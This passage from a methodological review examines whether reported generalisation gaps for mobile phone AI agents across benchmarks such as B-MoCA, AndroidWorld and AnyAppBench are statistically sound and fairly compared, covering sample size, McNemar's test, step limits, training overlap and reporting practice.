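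Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of D points when runs have a standard deviation of s points, the number of runs for each condition is about:

runs = 2 × (2.8 × s ÷ D)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per condition, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. By the same formula, three runs on each of two phones would usually detect a drop of about five points for GPT-4o in B-MoCA, if the tester already knew how much the runs varied. Like the interval above, this estimate applies only to those tasks on those two phones.

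### The same task with different details

In AndroidWorld, the random seed controls the details of each task, not the model's output. If the seed is fixed, every run repeats the same details, including any awkward ones.

Rawles and colleagues tested this by having their agent attempt each of a selection of tasks 20 times with the same details and 20 times with different ones. Its results generally varied more when the details changed. On two tasks, adding an expense and editing a note, the agent never succeeded with the fixed details but sometimes did with different ones, a gap larger than chance would readily explain.

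Across the whole benchmark, the agent's success rates with three different seeds averaged 29.0%, with a 95% interval of about ±9 points. With three results this varied, a single further score would have to differ from the average by about 18 points to fall outside the expected range. The agent's 28.4% on an older phone is therefore hard to interpret, because the phone may have made no difference or may have lowered the success rate by several points.

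### When repeated attempts are not new evidence

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how much of the variation in an agent's results comes from differences between tasks and how much from luck on the same task. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = V(task) ÷ (V(task) + V(run))

An ICC of 1 means the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task. An ICC of 0 means all the variation comes from luck between attempts. In most of the tests, agents answered each question 64 times. The questions required web searches, reasoning or other tools, rather than a phone. ICCs ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On the hardest questions in one benchmark, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63.

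The ICC helps show how much repeated attempts improve the precision of a benchmark score. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on 50 tasks, with an ICC of 0.6, and a tester runs each task 64 times. Treating the 3,200 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points. The correct standard error for estimating how well the agent would do on similar tasks is 5.5 points, because there are still only 50 tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues give both formulas, but only the one that separates tasks from repeated attempts is suitable here.

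They also recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. Following that rule can mean rejecting a better agent. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the rest has a success rate of 50% and an ICC of 1. Almost anyone would prefer an agent with a 95% chance of completing each task, but its ICC is 0 because no task is harder for it than any other. The ICC depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty as well as on the agent's consistency, so it can't measure reliability by itself.

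### Comparing the same tasks on two phones

Task difficulty adds a lot of variation to a single success rate, but much less to the difference in success rate between two phones tested on the same tasks. A task that is equally hard on both phones doesn't affect that difference. The tester can therefore look only at the tasks whose results differ between the phones.

McNemar's test does this. If the phones are equally difficult, a task that changes is as likely to change from failure to success as from success to failure, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if that were true. A net loss of nine tasks, the size of GPT-4o's fall between environments 100 and 101, can give quite different results:

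| Tasks lost | Tasks gained | Net loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 6 | 9 | 0.08 |

The first p-value, 2 × (1/2)⁹, is the chance that nine fair coins all land the same way. The last row has the same net loss, but so many tasks changed in both directions that the p-value would be above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The published totals for B-MoCA don't show which row is closest to the truth. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, two attempts on the same phone will have different results with probability 2 × p × (1 − p). GPT-4o's variation between runs suggests that the results of about 12 of the 131 tasks would change from one run to the next on the same phone. Some would probably change from failure to success and others from success to failure, so a comparison of single runs would be unlikely to look like the first row. With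 three runs on each phone, a tester can compare each task's number of successes out of three, which reduces the effect of chance.

McNemar's test also assumes that tasks change independently. B-MoCA's 131 tasks use only 18 apps, so one missing icon can affect many of them. If all nine lost tasks were in Wikipedia, the same missing icon would explain all nine losses, and a p-value of 0.004 would greatly overstate the evidence about rearranged home screens in general.

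Tran and colleagues allowed for this kind of dependence when they tested whether written plans help agents. In the half of their benchmark where plans helped, the gain was 3.2 points. If all 2,285 pairs of attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1.3 to 5.0 points. They instead used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample at random from the results and recalculates the gain. Each draw kept all of an agent's attempts in one app together. This gave a wider interval, from 0.3 to 6.1 points, which only just excluded zero.

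### How many tasks a comparison needs

The number of tasks needed for a paired comparison depends on the net loss, d, and on the share of tasks that change in either direction, c. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual threshold, the number is about:

tasks = (1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − d²))² ÷ d²

If 20% of tasks change and the net loss is five points, then 12.5% of tasks are lost and 7.5% are gained, and the formula gives about 625 tasks. The 20% figure is realistic because almost exactly that share of pairs changed in the test of written plans above.

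With B-MoCA's 131 tasks and one run per phone, a tester could reliably detect a loss of about 11 points or more at that rate of change. More runs would lower this threshold by averaging out some of the luck. If only 10% of tasks changed, 312 tasks, half as many as before, would be enough to detect a five-point loss.

The test is almost useless on very small sets of tasks. In *VenusBench-Mobile*, GPT-5.1 completed eight of 20 tasks with the original instructions and three with Chinese ones. If it lost five tasks and gained none, the p-value would be 0.06; if it lost six and gained one, the p-value would be 0.13. With any set of 20 tasks, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if at least six tasks change, and six are enough only if they all change in the same direction. GPT-5.1's fall was also the largest among 36 comparisons (nine agents in four changed settings), and the largest of many noisy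 results tends to exaggerate the real effect.

The evidence from the tablet is stronger because it combines several agents. Seven of the nine did worse on the tablet and none did better, which would give a p-value of 0.016 if the agents were independent. They are not, so the evidence is weaker than this p-value implies.

### How far apart eight scores can be by chance

An agent's scores on the eight versions of the apps in *OpenApps* would differ somewhat even if all the versions were equally hard.

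Suppose each score comes from 45 independent attempts, with three seeds on each of 15 tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance of success each time. The standard error of each score is 7.5 points, and the highest and lowest of the eight scores will be about 21 points apart on average. With only two versions, the average difference would be about eight points. Because the range grows as testers add versions, it is hard to compare ranges between benchmarks.

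By this standard, chance could explain Claude Sonnet 4's range of 13 points but not UI-TARS's range of 38. For an agent that succeeds as rarely as Kimi-VL, chance would produce a range of about 15 points, and Kimi-VL's was 27. However, the calculation overstates how much scores would vary by chance. *OpenApps* appears to have used more than 45 attempts per version, and an agent that always completes some tasks and never completes others varies less than one with an even chance on every task. GPT-4o's eight scores had a range of only six points.

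### When the apps are the sample

AnyAppBench has many attempts but few apps. Tran and colleagues report that 11 agents lost an average of 11.4 points in new apps, with a 95% interval from 9.1 to 14.1. They calculated the interval by resampling individual combinations of agent, app and task template, so it shows how precise the average is for the apps they chose but doesn't fully account for how the result might differ with other apps.

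That uncertainty could be large, because there are only 11 original apps and 41 new ones. If we treat the apps as the sample, the published app-by-app results for all 13 agents give an average loss of about 15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly ±14. This counts Google Clock as the original clock app. The paper also names a different app as the original, and using that one gives a loss of 10 points with an interval of ±12, which includes zero.

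A fairer calculation compares apps only within the same category, so that easy categories such as text messages don't add to the spread. It gives a loss of about 14 ± 9 points with one clock app and 10 ± 10 points with the other. A loss in new apps still looks likely, but the uncertainty about its typical size is much wider than the published interval.

More runs would hardly help, because results varied far more between apps than between runs. In the five categories for which Tran and colleagues report the runs separately, the gap was 15.6, 15.3 and 18.6 points in the three runs. Across the new apps, the standard deviation of an agent's success rate was typically between 20 and 37 points.

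### Dividing a fixed budget

Mustahsan and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed number of attempts between tasks and repeated runs. The error from luck between runs depends only on the total number of attempts. Adding tasks is the only way to reduce the error from differences in task difficulty. In their example of 400 attempts, where tasks vary five times as much as runs, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would nearly halve it again.

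The same reasoning applies to environments. B-MoCA's main experiment used 1,179 attempts per model, divided as in the first row below. With the invented variances from the first table, these are the standard errors for the average gap between the reference phone and changed phones, using the same number of attempts:

| How the tester uses 1,179 attempts | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| Reference phone and two changed phones, three runs each | 4.9 points |
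| Reference phone and eight changed phones, one run each | 3.5 points |
| Reference phone three times, six changed phones once each | 3.3 points |

The third plan is slightly better than the second because every changed phone is compared with the same reference phone. An unlucky run on the reference phone therefore distorts the gap six times as much as an unlucky run on one of the six changed phones.

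This assumes that the changed phones are a random sample of the variety the tester cares about. A tester who wants to find out why agents fail should still change one feature at a time, but use several versions of each change. For icon position, that could mean testing six random home screens instead of testing one six times.

Some evaluations should use more of their runs to repeat the same tasks. A developer checking whether an update has made an agent two points better on a fixed phone and set of tasks needs many runs. So does anyone measuring how often an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task. Even in a test of many environments, repeating a small part shows how much results vary by chance, which running everything once cannot show.

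New apps also take more work to add than new home screens. A script can set up another home screen in B-MoCA, whereas each new app in AnyAppBench needs ten success detectors and ten checks by hand. A tester may therefore have to use fewer apps than the formula's recommended number, but can at least choose them from many categories instead of adding more apps of the same kind, such as clocks.

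## Is a zero-shot comparison between environments a fair one?

Testing more phones, tasks and runs gives a more precise estimate of the generalisation gap, but it can't correct an unequal comparison. The model's training may have included the reference environment. The changed phone may make the task longer as well as less familiar. The two success rates may come from different test set-ups, or the prompt may suit one phone better than the other.

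### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In B-MoCA, "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no worked examples. The model's training data may still have covered the phone or the app. GPT-4o's, for example, could have included help pages for Google's clock app or screenshots of Android's settings.

A model's familiarity with the environments matters most when it is unequal. If the model has practised only in the reference environment, the performance gap will be larger than if both environments were equally familiar. If it has also practised in the supposedly new environment, the gap will understate how much performance it would lose in an unfamiliar one. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the training exposure of commercial and specialised models is "generally unknown", and they describe AnyAppBench as a test of fixed agents, not of strictly unseen apps.

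### How one system reached 100% on AndroidWorld

AndroidWorld's apps, tasks and success detectors are public, so developers can run the benchmark repeatedly, study the failures and adjust their agents. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100% on 9 November 2026. Each score came from a single trial, and a leaderboard note says that one of the systems used models trained on AndroidWorld tasks.

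Favreau and colleagues also describe in detail how they developed their own system, Minitap's mobile-use. It divides the work among five agents that plan, track sub-goals, read the phone's state, choose actions and carry them out. The first version had a success rate of 83.2%. The team then improved it over 27 rounds, using twelve random seeds. For the final test, they used three new seeds chosen in advance.

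The 100% in the paper's title means the system completed every task at least once in three attempts. Its success rate over all attempts was 98.0%, and it completed 94.0% of the tasks all three times.

The new seeds change the details of the tasks, which guards against memorisation. The success rate on the 92 tasks with new details was still 97.5%. But the team had used the same task templates and apps throughout development, so the test covers only the mildest kind of novelty, which is new details in familiar tasks.

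Some of the rules the team added also fit AndroidWorld closely. In one task, the agent has to copy certain expenses from a file that marks them as "Reimbursable". The task counts as a success only if the copied notes leave out that marker, so an agent that copies them exactly will fail. Versions of the initial system failed this task in all 24 attempts. The final system has a rule that such markers are not part of the record. Another rule counts an event at exactly 3 pm as "after 3 pm", as one of AndroidWorld's calendar tasks requires. An agent following that rule would lose points on a benchmark where "after 3 pm" excludes 3 pm itself.

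Favreau and colleagues reply that each change addresses a general type of failure, and they disclose the few rules that depend on an instruction's wording. They also tested the system on MobileMiniWoB++, a set of short tasks on simple web pages, which they had not used during development. The final version scored 7.1 points higher there than the first, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 14.7. This is modest evidence that the changes help elsewhere, and the team accepts that the changes may still favour AndroidWorld.

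The system ran on cloud emulators, a standard emulator and real Pixel 7 phones, but each task ran on only one of these, so the results can't be used to measure a generalisation gap. Favreau and colleagues warn that the system sometimes has to tap by coordinates, which may fail when the layout, theme or display scale changes.

### What an overlap check can show

Researchers who train their own agents can compare the training data with the test. The team behind *OpenMobile-2* did this for the instructions. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, a and b:

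similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. The training set had 7,718 different instructions for apps on Android emulators. Of these, 86 (1.11%) scored above 0.7 against the most similar AndroidWorld instruction. None scored above 0.9, and none was an exact copy.

Copied instructions are therefore unlikely to explain the trained agents' results. But the 1.11% is a share of the training instructions, so it doesn't measure how many of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks are affected. The 86 instructions might all resemble a single task or, between them, most of the 116.

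The check also covers only the wording of tasks, not the apps. The training apps included several from AndroidWorld, such as the notes app Markor and the map app OsmAnd, so an agent could learn their menus from differently worded tasks. It also doesn't cover what the underlying Qwen models had learned before this training.

Another experiment in *OpenMobile-2* controls exposure to apps directly. The researchers kept the number of training demonstrations at 2,000 but varied the number of apps they covered from 15 to 53. Every training set included the same 15 apps, and the test also included AndroidWorld apps that were in no training set.

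| Apps in training | Success in the 15 familiar apps | Success in the unseen apps | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 73.7% | 60.7% | 13.0 |
| 53 | 71.4% | 67.5% | 3.9 |

The familiar and unseen apps have different tasks, so some of each gap between them may come from task difficulty. Task difficulty can't explain why the gap shrank, because the test tasks stayed the same. The experiment also separates the variety of training data from the amount, which B-MoCA's comparison of seven and 35 training phones did not. It is good evidence that training on more apps can narrow the gap, although the unseen apps were new only to this stage of the model's training.

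### When the changed phone makes the task longer

B-MoCA gives each task the same step limit on every phone, even if the task takes more steps on some phones than on others. "Open Calculator" has a limit of four steps. If the icon is on the home screen, the agent needs one tap and has three steps left. If it isn't, the agent has to swipe up and then tap, which leaves two steps, or one if it also has to scroll.

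The same count for other tasks gives these numbers of spare steps:

| Task | Step limit | With the icon | Without the icon | Without the icon, with one scroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Calculator | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Enter "1" in Calculator | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Call 911 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Call the White House | 17 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Spare steps let an agent recover from mistakes. The task of opening Wikipedia also has a limit of four steps. Suppose an agent taps the Walmart icon because Wikipedia's is missing from the home screen. It can still succeed by returning to the home screen, swiping up and tapping Wikipedia on its fourth step. If it also has to scroll down the app list to find Wikipedia, it needs a fifth step and fails, even though it noticed its mistake and recovered sensibly.

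A fixed step limit can produce a large gap between phones even if an agent is equally reliable on all of them. Suppose an agent wastes 30% of its steps at random, through replies in the wrong format or taps that do nothing. Its chance of opening Calculator within four steps is 99% on a phone where this takes one useful step, 92% where it takes two and 65% where it takes three. The gap between phones could therefore reach 34 points.

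Lee and colleagues see the search for a missing app as part of the test, which is reasonable because users expect an assistant to find their apps. They set the step limits to make the test rigorous. For Instagram, where the agent uses a logged-in account, they kept tasks and limits short to reduce the risk of losing or exposing data. A shortage of steps also can't explain why GPT-4o tapped Walmart. B-MoCA's comparison is therefore a fair measure of how often an agent finishes within the limit on each phone, but a poorer measure of how much the unfamiliar layout confuses it.

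The problem also affects comparisons between apps, because Tran and colleagues set one step limit per task template, regardless of how many steps the task takes in each app.

A generous limit reduces the problem, as in AndroidReality, where agents can take 20 times as many steps as a person needs. But it also lets longer runs count as successes. Favreau and colleagues did not enforce AndroidWorld's usual limit, and 35 of their final system's 341 successes used more actions than that limit allows. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 98% to about 88%, though the system might have used fewer actions under a strict limit.

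### Running a reference in every environment

To tell whether an agent failed to generalise or faced a harder task, a tester can have a script or a person do the same task in each environment.

A script given the right controls in advance can find the shortest route and check that the success detector works. Favreau and colleagues used such scripts. On their cloud emulators, all 24 attempts at one stopwatch task failed because the detector required two elements labelled "Stopwatch" and the clock app there had only one. After the team confirmed with a script that the task was possible on the standard emulator, they moved it there for the final test. Without this check, the failures could have looked like evidence that agents can't cope with a different clock app.

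B-MoCA might benefit from the same check. Its published task list gives the same stored value for enlarging Wikipedia's text to 180% as for shrinking it to 50%. This may be a misprint, but if the code contains the same value, an agent that follows the instruction to enlarge the text will fail on every phone, and the task can't contribute to the gap.

A script won't show how hard a screen is to read or an unfamiliar control is to use. For that, testers need people, preferably several who are new to both phones and use them in random order. The tester can then subtract people's loss from the agent's:

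excess gap = agent's loss − people's loss

If an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 50% in a new environment and people's falls from 95% to 90%, the excess gap is 20 minus 5, or 15 points. In Gan and colleagues' test of pop-ups and other faults, people lost less than one point, so almost all of the models' loss was excess. The subtraction is only a rough guide, because people may need more time or more steps in the new environment even if they still nearly always succeed.

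The step counts can also help set fairer limits. B-MoCA allows four steps to open Calculator, which is four times what the task needs when the icon is on the home screen. Without the icon, the task needs two steps, so the same multiple would allow eight. If the gap between environments disappears under the new limit, the changed phone had mainly made the task longer. If the agent still fails with plenty of steps, on a phone that people manage easily, the failure is much better evidence of poor generalisation.

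Lee and colleagues already have demonstrations of six tasks on the training phones. Recording the same tasks on the ten test phones would take only 60 more.

### Reference scores from another study

A gap can also be misleading if its two success rates come from different studies. For two of the eight agents in AndroidReality, the UI-TARS models, Liu and colleagues took the success rates on the unaltered phone from an earlier paper.

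The published figures imply that UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the largest loss of the eight, falling 37 points from 64.2% to about 28%, and that UI-TARS-7B-SFT had the smallest, falling from 33.0% to about 26%. Differences in the prompt, step limit, software or model version between the two studies could explain part of either loss.

Results for three of the other agents show how much this can matter. Liu and colleagues ran these agents on the unaltered phone themselves, and the scores they obtained can be compared with scores published elsewhere. Favreau and colleagues cite the published scores for GUI-Owl-7B, and *OpenMobile-2* cites those for the other two.

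| Agent | Unaltered phone, published elsewhere | Unaltered phone, same study | Gap with the published score | Gap within the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% | 63.8% | 18.1 points | 15.5 points |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 69.0% | 56.9% | 31.9 points | 19.8 points |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.4% | 67.7% | 26.3 points | 24.6 points |

Using the published score for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B would have widened the gap by 12 points, even though the agent's performance on the altered phone would have been the same.

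The borrowed scores also make the results for each type of alteration less reliable. Liu and colleagues compare each UI-TARS agent's scores under display changes, interruptions and action faults with the same overall score, but the GUI-Owl results showed that the tasks in the three groups are not equally hard.

According to the paper's description of its method, every model ran on both the unaltered and the altered phone. If the team has its own results for UI-TARS on the unaltered phone, publishing them would solve the problem. The main conclusion doesn't depend on those results, because all six GUI-Owl agents lost at least 13 points relative to unaltered-phone scores from the same study.

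Favreau and colleagues are more careful with their own scores. They tested the first and final versions of their system on AndroidWorld with different seeds and different numbers of attempts, so they report the two results side by side without calculating an improvement.

### What changes when the prompt changes

Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o few-shot, with three worked examples in the prompt. Each example was a complete human demonstration of the same task on one of the training phones, with a description of every screen and the action that the person took. These are the average success rates across B-MoCA's test phones:

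| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an alarm for 10:30 am | 87% | 83% | −4 |
| Create the same alarm for every weekday | 33% | 67% | +34 |
| Open the "add a language" page | 77% | 80% | +3 |
| Enter "cos(180)" in the calculator | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Call the White House | 0% | 30% | +30 |
| Turn off three topics in Wikipedia's feed | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Average | 41% | 49% | +8 |

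Almost all of the improvement came from the weekday alarm and the phone call. The percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per task, which would mean the weekday alarm rose from 10 successes to 20 and the Wikipedia task fell from 9 to 6. Chance could explain the drop on the Wikipedia task.

The demonstrations sometimes misled the agent. Lee and colleagues found that it often copied the last action of a demonstration, regardless of what stage of the task it had reached. Copying is especially risky on a different phone. In one demonstration, the last action is to tap element 74, but on another phone that number may belong to a different app.

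Giving the agent examples might widen the gap, because all the examples came from Pixel 3s, most of them in English, and might help most on similar phones. Or it might narrow the gap by showing the agent how to find an app that isn't on the home screen. The published averages combine all ten test phones, so they can't show which happened.

The few-shot examples also differed between models. Llama 3 couldn't take in as much text as the others, so it received three single steps instead of three complete demonstrations. This may explain some of the difference between its few-shot score and GPT-4o's.

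The software around a model can matter even more than examples. Favreau and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to make the decisions in three versions of their initial system:

| System | 90 AndroidWorld tasks | 62 short web-page tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent without extra tools or checks | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| One agent with them | 53.3% | 78.2% |
| Five agents with them | 79.4% | 70.2% |

The five-agent version used cheaper models for the other roles, but using Gemini throughout gave almost the same AndroidWorld score, 78.9%. With the extra tools and checks, a single agent scored 25 points higher on the web-page tasks than on AndroidWorld, while the five-agent version scored nine points lower. The two sets contain different tasks, so neither difference is a generalisation gap. But the results show that the same model can seem better suited to either benchmark, depending on the system around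 it.

B-MoCA's zero-shot test gave each model the same prompt on every phone, so changes in the prompt can't explain the gap in a model's scores between phones. Lee and colleagues also found that all three models could follow the required format. The comparison between phones is fair for that prompt and that form of screen description. GPT-4o scored 13 points lower on the Korean phone than on the standard one, but that gap may differ with worked examples, full-size screenshots or a different set of tools.

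### What to report

A study that compares success rates between environments should report:

- what "zero-shot" means in the test, and what the researchers know about the model's exposure to the apps, tasks and devices
- how often the developers used the benchmark while improving the agent, and which details, tasks, apps and phones they kept for the final test
- the step limit in each environment, the number of steps that a person or script needs there, and how many of the agent's failures reached the limit
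- whether a person or script has confirmed that every task is possible and every success detector works in each environment
- whether the reference score comes from the same study, with the same model version, software, prompt and limits
- the full prompt, the form and resolution of the screen input, and the source of any worked examples
- the gap with at least one other reasonable prompt
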